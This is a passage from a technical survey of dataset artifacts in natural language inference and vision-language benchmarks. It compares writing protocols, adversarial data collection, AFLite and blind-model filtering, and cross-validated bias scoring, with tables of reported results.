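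In the hard part, the overlap rule's score fell by 17 points, but the length rule scored higher than before filtering. *SEA-NLI* attributes the rise to a surplus of entailments in that part. The surplus also affects the overlap rule's score, so neither score is fully comparable with those in the other columns.

A fixed rule can also miss a clue that now predicts the opposite label. If rewriting had given entailments the lowest overlap, the rule would have scored badly even though overlap still predicted the label. The classifier that Parrish and colleagues trained on overlap alone would have learned the reversed pattern, so it is a safer test of whether an overlap limit has worked.

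## Changing what the annotator starts from

In SNLI and MNLI, writers start with a premise and three empty text boxes. Word bans and overlap limits restrict what they write there. Dataset builders can also leave the wording free and change the starting material, giving writers a longer premise, a box that already contains a sentence, a second premise to compare with the first, or two finished sentences that only need a label.

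### Five versions of one writing task

Bowman and colleagues compared several of these options in their 2020 study of new protocols. Nineteen professional annotators, about ten per version, wrote hypotheses about text from Wikipedia. Each version produced 8,500 training items:

- **Baseline:** a single sentence as the premise and an empty box for each label, as in MNLI.
- **Paragraph:** the same boxes, but a whole paragraph as the premise, averaging 67 words instead of 23.
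- **Premise in the box:** each box starts with a copy of the premise, which the annotator edits or deletes.
- **Similar sentence in the box:** each box starts with another Wikipedia sentence that has the same subject and shares many words with the premise.
- **Contrast:** the annotator sees a similar second sentence next to the premise, and writes one sentence that is true only of the premise and one that is false only of the premise.

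In one item from the version where the text box starts with the premise already in it, the premise mentions a standpoint that people believe will "promote" a right of Deaf people. The annotator changed "promote" to "demote" and shortened the sentence. If all three hypotheses keep most of the premise, the words they share can't predict the label. Minimal edits to finished items work the same way.

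The table shows how well RoBERTa did on new items from each dataset when given only the hypothesis and when given both sentences. The contrast version's scores are not comparable with the others because it has only two labels. Bowman and colleagues left out the neutral label because they found no simple way to ask for neutral sentences.

| Percent correct | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|
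| Baseline | 57.9 | 84.8 |
| Paragraph | 48.3 | 78.3 |
| Premise in the box | 40.4 | 82.9 |
| Similar sentence in the box | 45.1 | 82.5 |
| Contrast (two labels) | 56.9 | 91.6 |

In all three changes that used the full set of labels, the hypotheses revealed less about the labels. The evaluation sets may have had as few as 300 items, so the difference between 40.4% and 45.1% could be due to chance. The drop from 57.9% to 40.4% is much too large to be.

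Unclear labels would also lower a hypothesis-only score, but they explain little of the drop here. With paragraphs, accuracy with both sentences as input fell by 6.5 points. If random labels caused that whole drop, about 13% of the labels would be random. That would lower the hypothesis-only score by about 3 points, but it fell by 9.6.

The order of the work may explain part of the drop. Annotators worked on one version after another, and throughout the study they got feedback that discouraged habits such as writing shorter hypotheses for entailments. They had therefore received more of this feedback by the later versions than at the baseline.

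The word counts support the result. In the baseline, "never" occurred 255 times, 231 of them in contradictions. With the premise in the box, the word with the highest PMI was "years", and only 135 of its 239 uses were in neutral hypotheses. Bowman and colleagues also saw no clear link between label and word overlap in the two versions with text in the box, but their averages leave some doubt about this. With a similar sentence in the box, entailed hypotheses averaged 3.2 words that were not in the premise, while neutral ones averaged 6.2.

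### Sentences that are true of some images and false of others

The contrast version was modeled on NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about photographs introduced in *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Each worker received eight similar photographs, split at random into four pairs, then chose two of the pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of both and false of the other two. For example, one worker wrote that one image in the pair shows exactly two brown acorns, back to back in their caps, on green leaves.

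Each sentence then makes four items, two true and two false, so the sentence alone doesn't indicate the label. Workers labeled every item again, and Suhr and colleagues removed those whose new label differed from the writer's, leaving an average of 3.6 items per sentence. A network that read only the sentences scored 51.1% on the public test set, the same as always answering "true". Each sentence cost $0.65 and each item $0.18.

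Workers chose the pairs themselves because some random choices would have made the task impossible. This freedom can make the images alone a clue to the label. Suhr and Artzi (2019), in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, looked at the 33,866 image pairs that occur twice in the training data with different sentences. If workers had chosen at random, half of these pairs would have the same label both times, but 62.8% do. Suhr and Artzi suggest that workers tended to choose the two pairs that looked most alike.

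They calculated that a model could score at most 83.5% on the development set from the images alone. This ceiling is very loose because it assumes that the model correctly labels every pair that occurs only once. With random labels, the same calculation would still give about 79%. An image-only network scored 51.9% on the public test. LXMERT, which received images and text, scored 74.5% on that test and 73.1% on the image pairs that occur once with each label, so it made little use of the clue.

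Bowman and colleagues borrowed the writing task but not the step that balances the labels. They used the second premise only to constrain the annotator and left it out of their dataset, so each hypothesis has one label. A model can therefore still learn what annotators tend to write when they need a false sentence. Contradictions contained 77% of the occurrences of "only", 81% of "never" and 76% of "no", compared with the 50% expected by chance.

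The hypothesis-only score of 56.9% is 6.9 points above chance. On an equally large sample of MNLI without its neutral items, the score was 62.4%, 12.4 points above chance. The contrast therefore seems to have weakened the clues in the hypotheses, though MNLI had different annotators and source texts. Also pairing each hypothesis with the second premise, and having someone label the new pair, would have removed more of these clues, because a sentence written to be true would then appear once with the entailment label and once without it.

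### Fewer clues but no better training data

Bowman and colleagues mainly wanted data that would prepare models for other tasks. They trained the language models RoBERTa and XLNet on each dataset and then on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

| SuperGLUE score | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| No NLI training | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Baseline | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 70.3 | 67.3 |
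| Premise in the box | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar sentence in the box | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrast | 69.2 | 66.3 |

Every dataset helped, but the baseline helped most, even though its annotators received the least feedback. The size of its advantage is less certain. For the three-label versions, roughly half of RoBERTa's gap comes from one task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, on which the baseline model scored 76.9% and the others 65% to 68%. Few of the models in the study beat chance on that task, so the gap there may be partly luck. With XLNet, the same three versions trailed the baseline by only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

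Bowman and colleagues think that an empty box makes annotators more creative, that this helps training, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. Their experiments don't test this explanation directly. The versions with text already in the box may instead have exposed the model to less new language because annotators copied wording, as Huang and colleagues argued about edited pairs. That would not explain the result for paragraphs.

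They suggest that the new versions may still be useful for test data, where having fewer clues matters more than having varied language. The training result also matters less today, because current language models learn from far more text and many more tasks before anyone tests them on NLI.

### Labeling pairs instead of writing them

In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) had crowdworkers label sentence pairs without writing any sentences themselves. A program paired similar sentences from news articles for one dataset and from Wikipedia for another. For a third, they used a collection that matches English Wikipedia sentences with similar ones in five other languages, and machine-translated the foreign sentences into English. The matches are imperfect, so some pairs mean the same thing while others have little in common.

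Each of these datasets cost as much as one that workers wrote from scratch, $1,791 for news and $1,445 for Wikipedia. That money paid for about 3,000 written items, or for 6,400 to 6,900 labeled ones.

In the paired news data, negators were no longer the words most strongly associated with contradiction. The highest PMI with contradiction was 0.66, for "points", while "never" and "no" were both above 1.0 in the written news data. But pairing can also produce word clues. In the Wikipedia pairs, "census" reached 0.88 and "population" 0.86, probably because sentences about two towns' census figures are worded similarly but contain different numbers.

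Word overlap became a much stronger clue. The table shows the average share of distinct words that the two sentences have in common.

| Percent of words shared | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 23.5 | 18.4 | 18.1 |
| Written, Wikipedia | 31.2 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| Similar sentences, news | 46.6 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 52.7 | 31.7 | 29.7 |
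| Translated sentences, Wikipedia | 41.3 | 20.0 | 24.6 |

If two sentences come from separate sources, one is unlikely to follow from the other unless they say nearly the same thing in nearly the same words. A writer can produce an entailment that shares few words with the premise, but a search for similar sentences rarely finds one.

Hypothesis-only models are little help in comparing these datasets, because the training sets were so small. The model trained on the written Wikipedia data had a score on each of the five new test sets that exactly matched the share of contradictions in that set. It must have predicted "contradiction" every time, so its low scores don't mean that the data contained no clues.

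The paired data were no better for training, despite having twice as many items. RoBERTa averaged 56.6% on nine NLI test sets after training on the written news data, and 48.7% to 53.8% after training on the paired datasets. Training on the written Wikipedia data gave 53.6%, no better than the Wikipedia pairs. When Vania and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the paired data before five SuperGLUE tasks, its average fell by 3.7 to 5.3 points compared with no NLI training, while the written data changed it by half a point or less. BERT gained slightly from every dataset. Annotators also labeled the paired sentences less consistently, which may have contributed to the poor results.

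### Warnings and feedback for writers

A builder can also let writers start from an empty text box and warn them about possible shortcuts before they submit a sentence. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes VAIDA, a tool built for this. When a writer clicks a review button, seven circles turn red, yellow or green to show, for example, how similar the hypothesis is to the premise, how much it repeats earlier items and how strongly its words are tied to the label. The writer also sees the estimated chance that a reviewer will accept the item, and can then revise the sentence or ask the tool to replace the word that most affects a model's prediction.

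Arunkumar and colleagues tested VAIDA with 23 writers and 8 reviewers, including software developers and students, who produced 345 items. The writers found the work less demanding with the tool and learned to keep sentence length similar across labels. The level of artifacts fell by 45.8%, but this was measured only by the tool itself. Writers who try to turn the tool's circles green will improve its measures whether or not the label becomes harder to guess. A hypothesis-only model would be a more independent check, but 345 items are too few to train one.

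Models also did worse on the new items. BERT's performance was 20.7% lower with the colored circles than without feedback, and GPT-3's was 12.9% lower. Each condition had only 69 items, and unclear labels can also lower accuracy. The largest reported drop, 31.3% for BERT, came after a program had altered the items to mislead models, so it doesn't measure how much the writers improved. A full-scale trial with crowdworkers had not yet been run.

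Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested feedback from people more carefully in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a text. One group just wrote questions, and another also explained each question. The other two received training and several rounds of feedback, one group from experts and one from fellow workers, and only the better writers advanced to the next round. To measure leakage, Nangia and colleagues gave RoBERTa the text and the four options but not the question.

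| | Percent correct without the question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 69.9 | $1.75 |
| With explanations | 57.9 | $2.00 |
| Feedback from workers | 57.7 | $5.00 |
| Feedback from experts | 52.0 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback reduced leakage the most, but 52.0% is still about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Only a fifth of the workers who completed the training reached the final round, so some of the gain may come from selecting better writers. Counting the experts' time raises the cost to $4.23.

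Nangia and colleagues judged the explanations ineffective because they did little to make the complete questions harder. About half of the explanations in a sample were copies or near copies of others. Leakage still fell by 12 points in the explanation group, so a protocol can reduce clues without making a dataset much harder. None of the four datasets was clearly better for training.

### Language models as writers

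Vania and colleagues suggested that a large language model could write sentence pairs from scratch, but warned that this might add biases that are hard to diagnose. Grace Proebsting and Adam Poliak tested the idea in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received and a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. BERT correctly labelled 86% to 96% of new hypotheses from the same language model, compared with 72% on SNLI.

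Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. GPT-4 was therefore about as accurate as the crowdworkers, so poor labels don't explain why its hypotheses revealed far more about the labels. Agreement was lower for Llama 2 (89.7%) and Mistral (83.7%), mainly because of faulty entailments.

Some of the clues seem to come from the example in the instructions. Its true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and Mistral used "There" 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments, which is enough for more than a third of its entailments to contain the word. The neutral example contained "catch", which became a sign of neutral hypotheses in Llama 2's data. The same example probably influenced SNLI's crowdworkers too, but with so many writers, no single habit could affect as much of the data.

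Proebsting and Poliak's setup made repetition more likely. They gave each model one premise at a time, so it could not follow the advice to avoid reusing sentences. They also used only one prompt and did not filter the output, so their results show what happens when a language model simply replaces the crowdworkers, not what a more careful procedure could achieve.

Prompting a model separately for each kind of hypothesis can also create shortcuts. The first attempt at *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), a dataset about implied meaning, worked this way. Asking the model to justify its sentences made them more accurate, but the neutral hypotheses were much shorter than the others and nearly all the contradictions contained a negation. The model wrote one kind of hypothesis at a time, so it had no way to match them in length or wording.

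*SEA-NLI* used GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and set rules for all three hypotheses about a premise. Their lengths could differ by at most four words. Contradictions could not simply add "not" or "no", and entailments could not rely on replacing a general noun with a specific one, such as "animal" with "dog". Neutral hypotheses could not contain words such as "might" or "possibly", and neither neutral nor contradictory hypotheses could contain words such as "all" and "only". In a pilot, the builders still found frequent words tied to one label, so they banned those in the final prompt too.

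Several of these rules apply to only one or two labels, so they can create the opposite clue, just as banning a word for one label does. The length limit restricts how much the hypotheses can differ in length but not which one is longest, so length can still predict the label.

The low hypothesis-only scores for *SEA-NLI* don't rule out such clues. The models tested were prompted but not trained on the dataset, so they had no chance to learn the patterns in GPT-5.2's output. Even with detailed rules, native speakers who reviewed every item had to change 8.89% of the labels.

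## Using models to reject items that can be solved without the task

Word bans, overlap limits and new writing tasks mostly target clues that someone has already noticed. A trained model can pick up clues that nobody has listed, so dataset builders also use models to decide which items to keep. Some builders ask people to keep writing until a model fails. Others delete finished items whose answers a model can predict, either from the whole item or from its text alone.

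### Writing until a live model fails

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had crowdworkers write hypotheses against a live model:

1. The worker gets a passage of several sentences and a label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model predicts the label, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each of the three labels.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If it is wrong, the worker explains what probably misled it.
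4. Two other people check the label of every item that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties.

In one item, the passage describes a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby field. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model predicted "neutral".

Nie and colleagues collected the data in three rounds. In the first, workers tried to fool BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For the next two, the researchers switched to RoBERTa and added the items from earlier rounds to its training data. They also trained several copies with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

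The test sets contain only items that fooled the opponent and passed the check. Such items became harder to write between the first round and the third. Their share of all hypotheses fell from 18.3% to 8.6%, and the average time for each rose from 3.3 to 4.7 minutes, compared with roughly a minute for an ordinary NLI hypothesis.

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the new test sets, where random guessing scores 33.3%. "All data" means SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset and all three rounds.

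| Percent correct | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, trained on all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| Hypothesis only, trained on all data | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 |

The clues that a model learns from SNLI and MNLI don't help it on the new data. The models that the writers were trying to fool had learned those clues too, so a hypothesis that followed the old patterns would rarely have fooled them. But a hypothesis-only model that also trained on the new data beat guessing by 9 to 16 points, so the writers had left new clues. Writers also left new clues in the Chinese dataset that limited negators.

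In the last two rounds, adding the passage improved accuracy by less than three points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to difficult test items rather than poor training data, because RoBERTa scored about 86% on MNLI after training on their data alone.

### Deleting items that simple classifiers predict

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, starts from a finished dataset and needs no writers. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it for WinoGrande, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on SNLI and other datasets. On SNLI it works as follows:

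1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. For every other item, record the numbers in the model's last layer before the output, which summarize the item.
2. Pick 50,000 items at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict the label from these numbers, and use it to predict the labels of all the other items.
3. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
4. Calculate how predictable each item is:

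   predictability = correct predictions of the item / all predictions made when it was not in the training pick

5. Delete the 10,000 most predictable items, but none with a score below 0.75.
6. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 10,000 of them reach 0.75.

Repeating the filtering matters because deleting some items changes which of the remaining ones are predictable. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of items in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the resulting dataset, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

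AFLite cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. The table compares the result with a random sample of the same size.

| Percent correct | All of SNLI | Random 92,000 | AFLite's 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The smaller size explains little of the drop. The 48.5% figure may overstate the remaining clues in the hypotheses. AFLite kept many more neutral items than contradictions, so always guessing "neutral" would score more than a third.

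But people's error rate also rose, from 12% to 22%. Unclear and mislabeled items are hard to predict, so a filter like this tends to keep them.

Filtering with models also deletes sound items that happen to be easy. In one deleted pair, "A man smiles" follows from a caption about a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand. Because the classifiers use a summary of both sentences, a high score can mean either that the item has an artifact or just that the inference is simple.

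AFLite can find clues that word counts miss. Sakaguchi and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much the distributions of WinoGrande items with each answer differed. Filtering by the PMI of single words lowered the divergence only from 2.53 to 2.42, while AFLite lowered it to 0.12. The comparison is biased toward AFLite, because AFLite filters on the same numerical summaries of the items that were used to calculate the divergence.

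Training on filtered data also helped RoBERTa on the HANS items where plain word overlap suggests the wrong answer. In tests by Le Bras and colleagues, the model scored 94.1% after training on 182,000 SNLI items kept by a milder run of AFLite, 88.4% after training on all of SNLI, and 56.6% after training on a random sample of 182,000 items. The deleted items had more word overlap, which probably explains the gain. On most other tests the differences were small.

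### Must a good test defeat current models?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting items that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They warn that this can remove all the items testing a skill that the task requires, if the model used for filtering has already mastered it. They also argue that ordinary test data can make a useful benchmark if they cover the task, have reliable labels and are numerous enough to separate good models. Their fourth requirement is that a benchmark should not reward harmful social biases.

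They also warn that such a test rewards models for being different from the filter model rather than better. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 items right, and 30 of their 100 mistakes are on the same items. If a builder keeps only the 100 items that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 70%. The test no longer includes the 70 items that only B got wrong. Filtering with B instead would reverse the scores.

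The results for *Adversarial NLI* show a milder version of this. All three models in the table trained on the same data.

| Percent correct | Round 1 (opponent BERT) | Round 2 (opponent RoBERTa) | Round 3 (opponent RoBERTa) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

RoBERTa led XLNet by six points on items written to fool BERT, but trailed it on items written to fool RoBERTa. The choice of model had a smaller effect with AFLite. On SNLI, RoBERTa beat BERT by 9.6 points when BERT supplied the representations used for filtering, and by 5.6 points when RoBERTa supplied them.

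A filter can also go out of date quickly. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, a test of common sense filtered against the models of 2018. Most of those models did poorly on it, but BERT soon solved it.

Nie and colleagues had already replied to some of these points. They argue that their method works with any opponent, that more varied opponents would make the items less dependent on any one of them, and that builders can collect another round when models catch up. New rounds do solve the problem of aging. The argument about varied opponents is plausible but untested here, because the last two rounds used only copies of RoBERTa.

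Nie and colleagues sorted 500 items per round by the reasoning they require. In the first round, 38% involved numbers, mostly dates and ages, which suggests that writers kept reusing what had worked. Williams, Thrush and Kiela later labeled all three development sets this way in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020). Researchers can use such labels to see what an adversarial test covers, but labeling doesn't add the items that are missing.

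The best argument for filtering comes from Bowman and Dahl's own figures. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. A test full of easy items would have to be very large, and they estimate that 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. But they would rather have experts add items to crowdsourced data, as in contrast sets, and keep adversarial writing for occasional competitions that measure how hard different systems are to fool.

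### Removing questions that models answer without the image

Bowman and Dahl's objection applies less to blind filters. These remove questions that models can answer without the image, so questions that are easy only with the image can stay.

Blind filters remove many questions from current benchmarks. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models from different companies 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images, and collected eight answers to each question from each model. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which covers school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has exam questions from many university subjects.

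The first filter removed questions that models answered correctly without the image more than 50% of the time on average, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 questions (40.7%). Then one filter removed questions that nearly every model answered correctly with the image, and another removed questions with faulty labels or scoring. After all three filters, 15.7% of MMMU remained.

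Filtering hardly changed how the 27 models ranked. Their rankings on the full and filtered sets had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. This is a weak check when the models differ widely in ability. The DatologyAI team (2026) found in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* that even random subsets soon reproduce the ranking of such models.

The DatologyAI team built a similar benchmark, DatBench, from 33 datasets, using 27 open models with 1 to 10 billion parameters as the blind filter. They sort the questions that models can answer blind into three kinds:

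- **World knowledge:** "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?" has the answer 4 in any diagram.
- **Visual stereotypes:** the answer to "What color is the toilet?" is usually "white".
- **Pure reasoning:** a question about how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30 already contains everything a model needs.

They report that models could answer over 70% of their VQA v2 questions without the image. A question counts as solved if enough of the 27 models get it right, so the percentage depends on how many models take part and how many have to succeed. This makes it different from a blind accuracy, such as the much lower 43% that a trained blind model scored in 2017.

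Lucky guesses matter a great deal here. If *M* models each guess correctly with probability *g*, independently of each other, then

chance that at least one is right = 1 − (1 − *g*)^*M*

If 27 models guess independently on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is 99.96%, so a rule that removes every question solved by at least one model would leave almost nothing. The DatologyAI team use that strict rule only for open answers and set higher thresholds for multiple-choice and counting questions. Even when each model has only a 1% chance of guessing an open answer, the chance that at least one is right is 24%. Yuan and colleagues average 40 answers per question, which makes luck unlikely to push a four-option question over their threshold. Averaging doesn't help if all the models lean towards "yes", because they then repeat the same lucky answer.

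Removing the answer options avoids much of this problem. When the DatologyAI team turned AI2D's multiple-choice questions into open ones, average accuracy with the image fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Some questions, such as those beginning "Which of the following", need their options. For these, the team rotates the options and gives credit only if a model is right in every order, so a model that always picks the first option scores zero.

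*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) shows that a benchmark with open answers can be hard to solve without its images and videos. An answer counts only if it meets every point on a checklist. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1%. The model was told not to guess when it had no images or videos, so 6.6% may be slightly too low.

The builders used the blind run only as a check, not as a filter. Human reviewers selected the tasks, accepting 522 of 3,466 (15.1%). They rejected the others mostly because the answer was plainly visible and needed no inference, or because people could not agree on it.

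Builders can also repair a question instead of deleting it. For the Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, annotators reworded or removed questions that models answered without the image. If models answered correctly more than about 60% of the time from the image and options without the question, annotators made the wrong options more plausible, added more of them or made the question open-ended.

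### Training a blind model on the test set

A blind filter built from existing models removes items those models can already answer, but it can miss patterns that a model would learn from the benchmark's own questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore recommend that builders train a blind model on the test set before releasing it. This training is meant to check the benchmark, not to prepare models that will later be evaluated on it.

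The method is cross-validation:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and answers of four parts, without the images or videos.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, and give each question a bias score, *s*(*x*). For multiple choice, this is the probability the model assigns to the right option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is.
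4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth part once.

This gives every question a score from a model that never trained on it. The average of these scores shows how much of the benchmark a model can solve from the text alone. Subtracting the untrained model's score from this average shows how much the trained models learned from the other questions. The procedure took 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms.

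| Blind score in percent | Untrained | Trained on the other questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains from unrounded scores.)

Before training, the model scored 24.2% on MMStar, whose builders had selected questions that need the image, and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions, a difference that an ordinary blind test, with no training, would not have found.

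Some of the patterns are simple. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects in a picture is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

To make such patterns easier to find, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simpler kind of model in which it is possible to see which features matter most. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can answer without using the visual input. The average is of little use for ceiling lights, which have a mean size of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm.

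A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test set, because training questions from the same templates contain them. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent gain in spatial understanding did not require the video.

### Pruning the biased questions

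Once the questions have bias scores, the builder can rewrite the most biased ones, choose objects with more varied answers, or delete questions. Brown and colleagues propose deleting the highest-scoring questions in batches and recalculating the scores after each batch, as AFLite does.

The published version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, instead uses hand-written rules for each question type. These rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%), such as those about objects close to the average size for their kind. The table shows how LLaVA-Video-7B did after the extra training.

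| | With video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Random removal of 54% | | | 12.4 |

Deleting predictable questions should lower the blind score to some extent, so the wider difference is better evidence that the remaining questions depend more on the video. Automatic pruning within each question type widened the difference less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. Removing a fifth of the questions without separating them by type left it at 12.4 points.

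Deletion also removed useful questions. Multiplying the accuracy gained from the video by the number of questions gives the video's total benefit, which fell by more than a third, from the equivalent of 636 correct answers to 394. The rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues advise against treating the new version as a direct replacement.

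The effect also varied between models. The difference widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, but narrowed by half a point for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the cross-validation on the pruned set, so it may contain new patterns.

### Why templated and knowledge-based questions differ

On MMMU, Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions on which training had most helped the blind model, but this worked no better than removing questions at random. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's advantage from seeing the images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points across 1,000 random removals. This is a weak test, because the same model's advantage barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

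The result still makes sense, because a template produces many questions with the same wording and different objects, so the answers to some help predict the others. If a model learns the sizes of ten dishwashers, it can guess the eleventh. MMMU's questions cover many subjects, and the answer to one about anatomy doesn't help with one about accounting. The blind model could learn little from the other questions, so ranking MMMU's questions by how much it had learned was close to ranking them at random.

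GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, mostly using knowledge from its earlier training. If a builder counts that knowledge as a shortcut, an ordinary blind filter can remove such questions. Benchmarks built from templates need the cross-validated test, because a model with no knowledge of the templates can score near chance at first and still learn their patterns later.

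### Deleting items compared with adding partners

Deleting items takes only computing time if the builder already has plenty of them, but it costs more if someone has to write them first. AFLite kept only 12,282 of about 53,000 valid WinoGrande questions, which raises the cost of each remaining question from $0.43 to about $1.86. Sakaguchi and colleagues released most of the others as extra training data, so the money spent on them was not wasted. By comparison, checking NaturalBench's linked groups cost less than a dollar per item.

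Which questions get deleted also depends on the model that does the filtering. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only 60% of the 1,000 questions on which training had helped most stayed the same. Their language model and random forest chose 1,132 questions for removal between them but agreed on only 68, partly because they ranked the questions in different ways. A sound complementary pair avoids this problem because it works against any blind model with fixed answers, including future ones.

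Complementary examples and model filtering can work against each other. Suppose a dataset asks "What color is the banana?" about a yellow banana and a green one. Blind models answer "yellow", so a filter that judges each item separately deletes the yellow banana and keeps the green one. AFLite split many of WinoGrande's twins this way. If this happens often, the unusual answer becomes the better guess, as in VQA-CP. A filter should therefore judge each pair as a whole and delete it only if blind models get both items right.

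Deletion is most useful for questions that have no complementary partner, which in VQA v2 were often those with the strongest language priors. A builder can keep the valid pairs and filter only the remaining questions, using a model that doesn't see the image. The benchmark then has fewer questions with one overwhelmingly likely answer, so it is a weaker test of whether a model would notice the rare case where that answer is wrong.

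## What balancing can and cannot achieve in principle

Complementary pairs, word bans and filters are all meant to stop some part of the input from predicting the answer. A dataset builder still has to decide which parts to balance and how far to go. In 2021 and 2022, several researchers studied these choices theoretically and reached opposite conclusions.

### A strict standard: no word should predict the label

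Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the fact that context can change what any word contributes to a text. "Amazing" usually goes with praise, but a reviewer can write "far from amazing" or use the word sarcastically, and a competent reader takes that into account. If a builder wants to test this competence, they argue, no word on its own should make one label more likely than another. They call a task a competency problem if, for every word,

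p(label | word) = 1 / number of labels

Any deviation counts as an artifact, even if no annotator caused it. For example, "amazing" is naturally more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones. Gardner and colleagues agree that a program for sorting reviews should use this pattern, but they want it removed from tests of how well a model understands language.

Real data never match the standard exactly, so they use a statistical test to tell bias from chance. For a word that occurs *n* times, with a share *p̂* of those occurrences in items with a given label,

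z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for NLI when the three labels are equally common. The result is the number of standard deviations between the actual share and the expected one.

In the part of the Chinese dataset OCNLI with limited negators, for example, one word for "only" occurred 216 times, 179 of them in contradictions. Without bias, the expected number in contradictions is 72, with a standard deviation of about 7. The excess of 107 gives a z-score of about 15. The table shows the same test for the three words with the highest PMI in that part, using counts from Hu and colleagues.

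| Word | Uses with the label it predicts | Share | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 至少, "at least" (entailment) | 105 of 110 | 95% | 0.91 | 13.8 |
| 只有, "only" (contradiction) | 179 of 216 | 83% | 0.86 | 15.4 |
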